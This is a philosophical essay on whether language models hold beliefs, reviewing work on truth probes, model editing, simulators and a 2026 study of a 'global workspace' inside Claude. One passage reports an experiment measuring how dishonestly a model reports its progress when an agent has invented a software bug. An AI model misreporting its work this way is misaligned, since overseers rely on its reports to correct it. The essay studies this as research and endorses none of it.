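The best-known argument against judging intelligence by behaviour alone is the philosopher Ned Block's. In 1981 he imagined a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to every possible exchange. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence. Nobody could build such a machine, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ strings of twenty words, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. A real chatbot that answered as well as Block's machine would have to reuse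 internal states across many questions, though it might use different states for different subjects.

The uniformity standard conflicts with dispositionalism over that possibility. Uniformity requires the same way of decoding truth to work for every topic. Suppose the second chatbot marks truths about cities along one direction and truths about numbers along another, and both guide its answers equally well. It has all the first chatbot's dispositions, so a dispositionalist who credits the first with beliefs must credit the second with them too. Anyone who makes uniformity a condition of belief has to disagree. Herrmann and Levinstein mostly avoid the conflict by justifying uniformity by what researchers need, but this makes it a standard for how easily researchers can read a model's beliefs. A failed search for one general mark of truth is then weak evidence that a model has no beliefs.

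### Representing without believing

Even representationalists need more than content to attribute beliefs to a model, because a state can represent something without being a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that language models have states that represent the world and ask whether any of them are beliefs. They argue that truth is the special standard of correctness for beliefs. If someone falsely believes that she is the head chef at a French restaurant, her belief is defective even if it gives her confidence in the kitchen, whereas she would make no mistake by only imagining it.

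Training on text seems to set a different standard. A pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, is meant to match the probabilities in that text. Its internal states, including any model of the world, are meant to help it do so. If a simpler and less accurate model of the world helped more, its inaccuracy would not make it defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained model's states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world and happen to be true.

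Further training can give a model's states the function of being true, for example if people rate its answers partly for truthfulness and developers train it on those ratings. The same could happen if a camera connects the model to its surroundings, or if someone deliberately selects true text for its training. Text that is mostly true by accident would not be enough. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the exact requirements are unclear, since raters reward what they *believe* to be true. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility proof relies on the same gap between the truth and an evaluator's verdict.

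On this account, Meng and colleagues' edits to GPT-2 XL changed no beliefs, because that model had only learned to predict text. The same edits to a chatbot trained for truthfulness might change its beliefs.

The account depends heavily on the difference between truth as a goal and truth as a means. Natural selection presumably favoured true beliefs, like the heart's pumping, only for their effects on survival. If those effects make truth the standard for human beliefs, then truth's usefulness in predicting text could make it the standard for a pre-trained model. Hofweber and colleagues could look for another source of the human standard, perhaps in how people criticise one another for believing falsehoods, but they would then have to show that a pre-trained model lacks it.

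The standard of correctness also matters to whether a model can be irrational. Some edited models complete a sentence with the new answer and then label that sentence false. A person who did this would seem irrational, but a model can be irrational only if rules of reasoning apply to it. They don't apply to a toaster, which is therefore *arational*. Hofweber and colleagues argue that they don't apply to a pre-trained model either, because its job is to match internet text, which contradicts itself, and it doesn't have to be consistent to do that. If the standard for a model's states is truth, however, they do have to be consistent, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

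They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition $p$. Researchers ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways the model could agree, $as(p)$, and all the ways it could disagree, $ds(p)$. The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

If a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to answers that agree, 0.2 to answers that disagree and 0.2 to replies that avoid the question, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The measure needs no probe and works for any model, including pre-trained ones that, on Hofweber and colleagues' own account, have no beliefs. So it measures the strength of a belief only if there are other grounds for thinking the model has one. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would also fail for a model that lies.

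Goldstein and Levinstein do not attribute beliefs to language models, for another reason. They argue that the models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. The models have internal states that carry information, affect the output and support familiar patterns of reasoning. Some of these states, such as those for colours and directions, share a structure with what they represent, and all of them result from a process of selection. But they hold that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. For example, someone who wants to see the Eiffel Tower and believes it is in Paris will tend to go there, and will look for another route if the trains stop running.

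For Goldstein and Levinstein, the test is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. Their example models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, are several generations old, so their evidence about action may be more out of date than their argument. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept whatever a field in its prompt contained. Stability remains a problem for that model, since its answers about Jupiter depended on the field.

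Goldstein and Levinstein also say that questions about representation are mainly about the network, while questions about action are mainly about the chatbot that developers build from it. If so, a probe and a behavioural test may examine different things, and we would need an argument for treating their results as evidence of a single belief.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers set out a programme for finding the kind of evidence that theories of belief call for. He wants researchers to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which combine an attitude with a proposition, as in believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to rain. Many interpretability methods find only concepts. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, can't be true or false by itself, and finding it doesn't reveal whether the model believes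 something about the bridge or wants to discuss it.

Chalmers calls his central challenge thought logging, which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. One entry might be "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with probability 0.9", and another "wants to save the customer money". A truth probe could at best supply the first kind of entry, and only for sentences that researchers thought to test. Each entry would also have to specify whose attitude it was.

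### Whose belief an edit changes

Suppose an edit makes a chatbot answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. If the chatbot is an agent that pursues goals, the edit changed its belief, and it should now plan trips to Rome for people who want to see the tower.

If the model is more like a database, the edit did not change any belief held by the model. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, and about the world from a dictionary, though neither the snow nor the dictionary knows anything. An edit would then resemble a misprint in an encyclopedia, which could give readers false beliefs even though the encyclopedia itself has no beliefs.

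The pseudonymous writer Janus popularised a third picture in the essay *Simulators* (2022). A model trained on the work of many authors can continue a text in many voices, and a chatbot's usual personality is one of the characters it can simulate. On this picture, the network doesn't have to share any character's views, just as a novelist doesn't.

Researchers could test which picture fits a particular edit, such as one that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, by asking the edited model to write as a tour guide in Paris, as a tour guide in Rome, and as its usual self. If all three place the tower in Rome, the edit has changed facts that every character draws on, which makes the model seem more like a database. If only the usual chatbot does, while the Paris guide still gives directions from the Louvre, the edit has changed something closer to one character's belief. The first result seems more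 likely because ROME averages the key for the tower over various preceding texts, but that average wasn't designed to test different voices.

Networks can separate what is true in a story from what a character believes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues decoded both from the activations of attention heads, the separate units within an attention step. Shifting these activations changed how well the models answered questions about what other people believe. This goes beyond the earlier probes that followed Alice's opinions, because it suggests that a network can encode two points of view at once. It doesn't follow that one of them is the network's own, since a novelist's notebook can list what happened separately from what each character thinks happened without believing any of it.

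### A workspace shared by many tasks

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that something more unified exists inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, mainly studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes at once without our awareness, and that we become aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that other processes can read. We can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The paper looks for these functions and takes no position on experience. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method from Hugging Face, also says that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

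The philosopher Stephen Stich proposed in 1978 that beliefs differ from subpersonal states because people can usually become aware of their beliefs and combine them with many others in reasoning. A state in early vision, by contrast, feeds into only a few processes. If some of a network's states were available for report and general reasoning, they would be better candidates for the whole model's beliefs than a direction that only a probe detects.

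To find such states, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for signs of disbelief. A small change to an activation $h_\ell$ at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ alters the last layer's vectors at the same position and later ones. The lens averages these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

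Applying the model's usual output step to $J_\ell h_\ell$ gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The average picks out words the activation promotes in many contexts, including words the model isn't about to say in the current context. Each word has its own direction in every layer. Combinations of a few of these directions make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and they explain at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

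They then swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though that word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step like this, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70 percent of the time.

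One state could also serve several tasks. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. So either many states are shared by fewer tasks than the example suggests, or the lens identifies them only roughly.

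Most of what the network encoded about a concept had little effect on its reports. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's vector into a part in the J-space, which accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced only the J-space part with another item's, the new item was among the model's five most probable answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they replaced only the remainder.

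An experiment on the language of a passage bears most directly on Stich's distinction. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" as Claude processed questions about a Spanish passage, Claude said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence, so the network was still using the information that the text was Spanish. The state behind Claude's report that the passage was in French also guided other inferences, which makes it more like a belief than the states that kept the continuation in Spanish.

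The J-space is only part of the network, so the mereological argument applies to it too. But these results describe how that part affects what the whole model says and infers, which makes them more useful to a theory of belief than a probe's accuracy. It is still unclear what the altered model believed about the passage. A representationalist could identify the belief with the state that guides reports and inference. Schwitzgebel has argued that when someone's dispositions conflict, there may be no yes-or-no answer about what they believe, and a model that says "French" but writes Spanish could be such a case.

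In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when they interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without asking for any reflection, on 27 tasks in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. This should especially interest a dispositionalist, because training a disposition to say something when asked also changed how the model acted when nobody asked.

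### What the workspace reveals about a subject

Shared access alone doesn't give a model a point of view. To look for one, Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one prompt, a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and said the pain was gone. While the post-trained model was still processing the message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". With a normal dose, it showed "safe". Before post-training, it showed words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses.

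They also made the post-trained model begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model argued for the forced choice in 88 percent of cases. In a third test, they told models to copy a sentence without thinking about a certain topic. The forbidden topic still usually appeared in the lens, and "damn" appeared in 82 percent of trials after post-training, compared with 30 percent before.

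Gurnee and colleagues conclude that post-training gives the J-space the assistant's point of view, and suggest more tentatively that the last result is a trace of the model monitoring itself. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the failure to suppress the topic caused "damn" to appear. The instruction alone may have produced it.

Another of their results fits the simulator picture better. Suppressing the J-space made Claude use flat, mechanical language to describe both its own experience and that of someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to support descriptions of anyone's experience, with some tendency after post-training to favour the assistant's view.

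*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three commentaries by outside experts whom Anthropic invited. In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that models have a set of states that are open to report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these states form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream has the structure of a global workspace, including separate modules that all receive its contents.

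They find strong evidence for the set, but aren't yet convinced that there is a stream. Some states might be accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for fiction, and these states might have little influence on one another. The lens would find both, because it selects states for their effect on words. This matters for the claim that there is a subject, because separately accessible states would not by themselves amount to one believer.

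Nanda, who also worked on Othello-GPT, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, though some effects were weaker. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of errors in the replication or because the model was less capable. In questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This could happen if the states for related concepts, such as France and Paris, overlap, so that changing one partly changes the other. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against this explanation for that model. Nanda is persuaded that models have something like a working memory, but gives no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

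The lens also falls well short of Chalmers's thought log. It lists words without showing how they fit together, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. A list containing "tower", "Paris" and "Rome" could accompany the belief that the tower is in Paris, the belief that it is in Rome, or a plan to visit both cities.

Even if the states form a stream, it isn't obvious whose stream it is. Butlin and his co-authors raise the question for consciousness, where the subject could be a single pass through the network or a whole conversation. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop workspace theory, see close parallels between Claude and the brain, but note that conversations don't change Claude's weights, so it keeps no lasting memory of them. They think it probably lacks any sense of a continuing self. If the subject is a conversation, editing the weights between conversations makes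 each new subject start out with the false belief about the Eiffel Tower, rather than changing an existing subject's mind.
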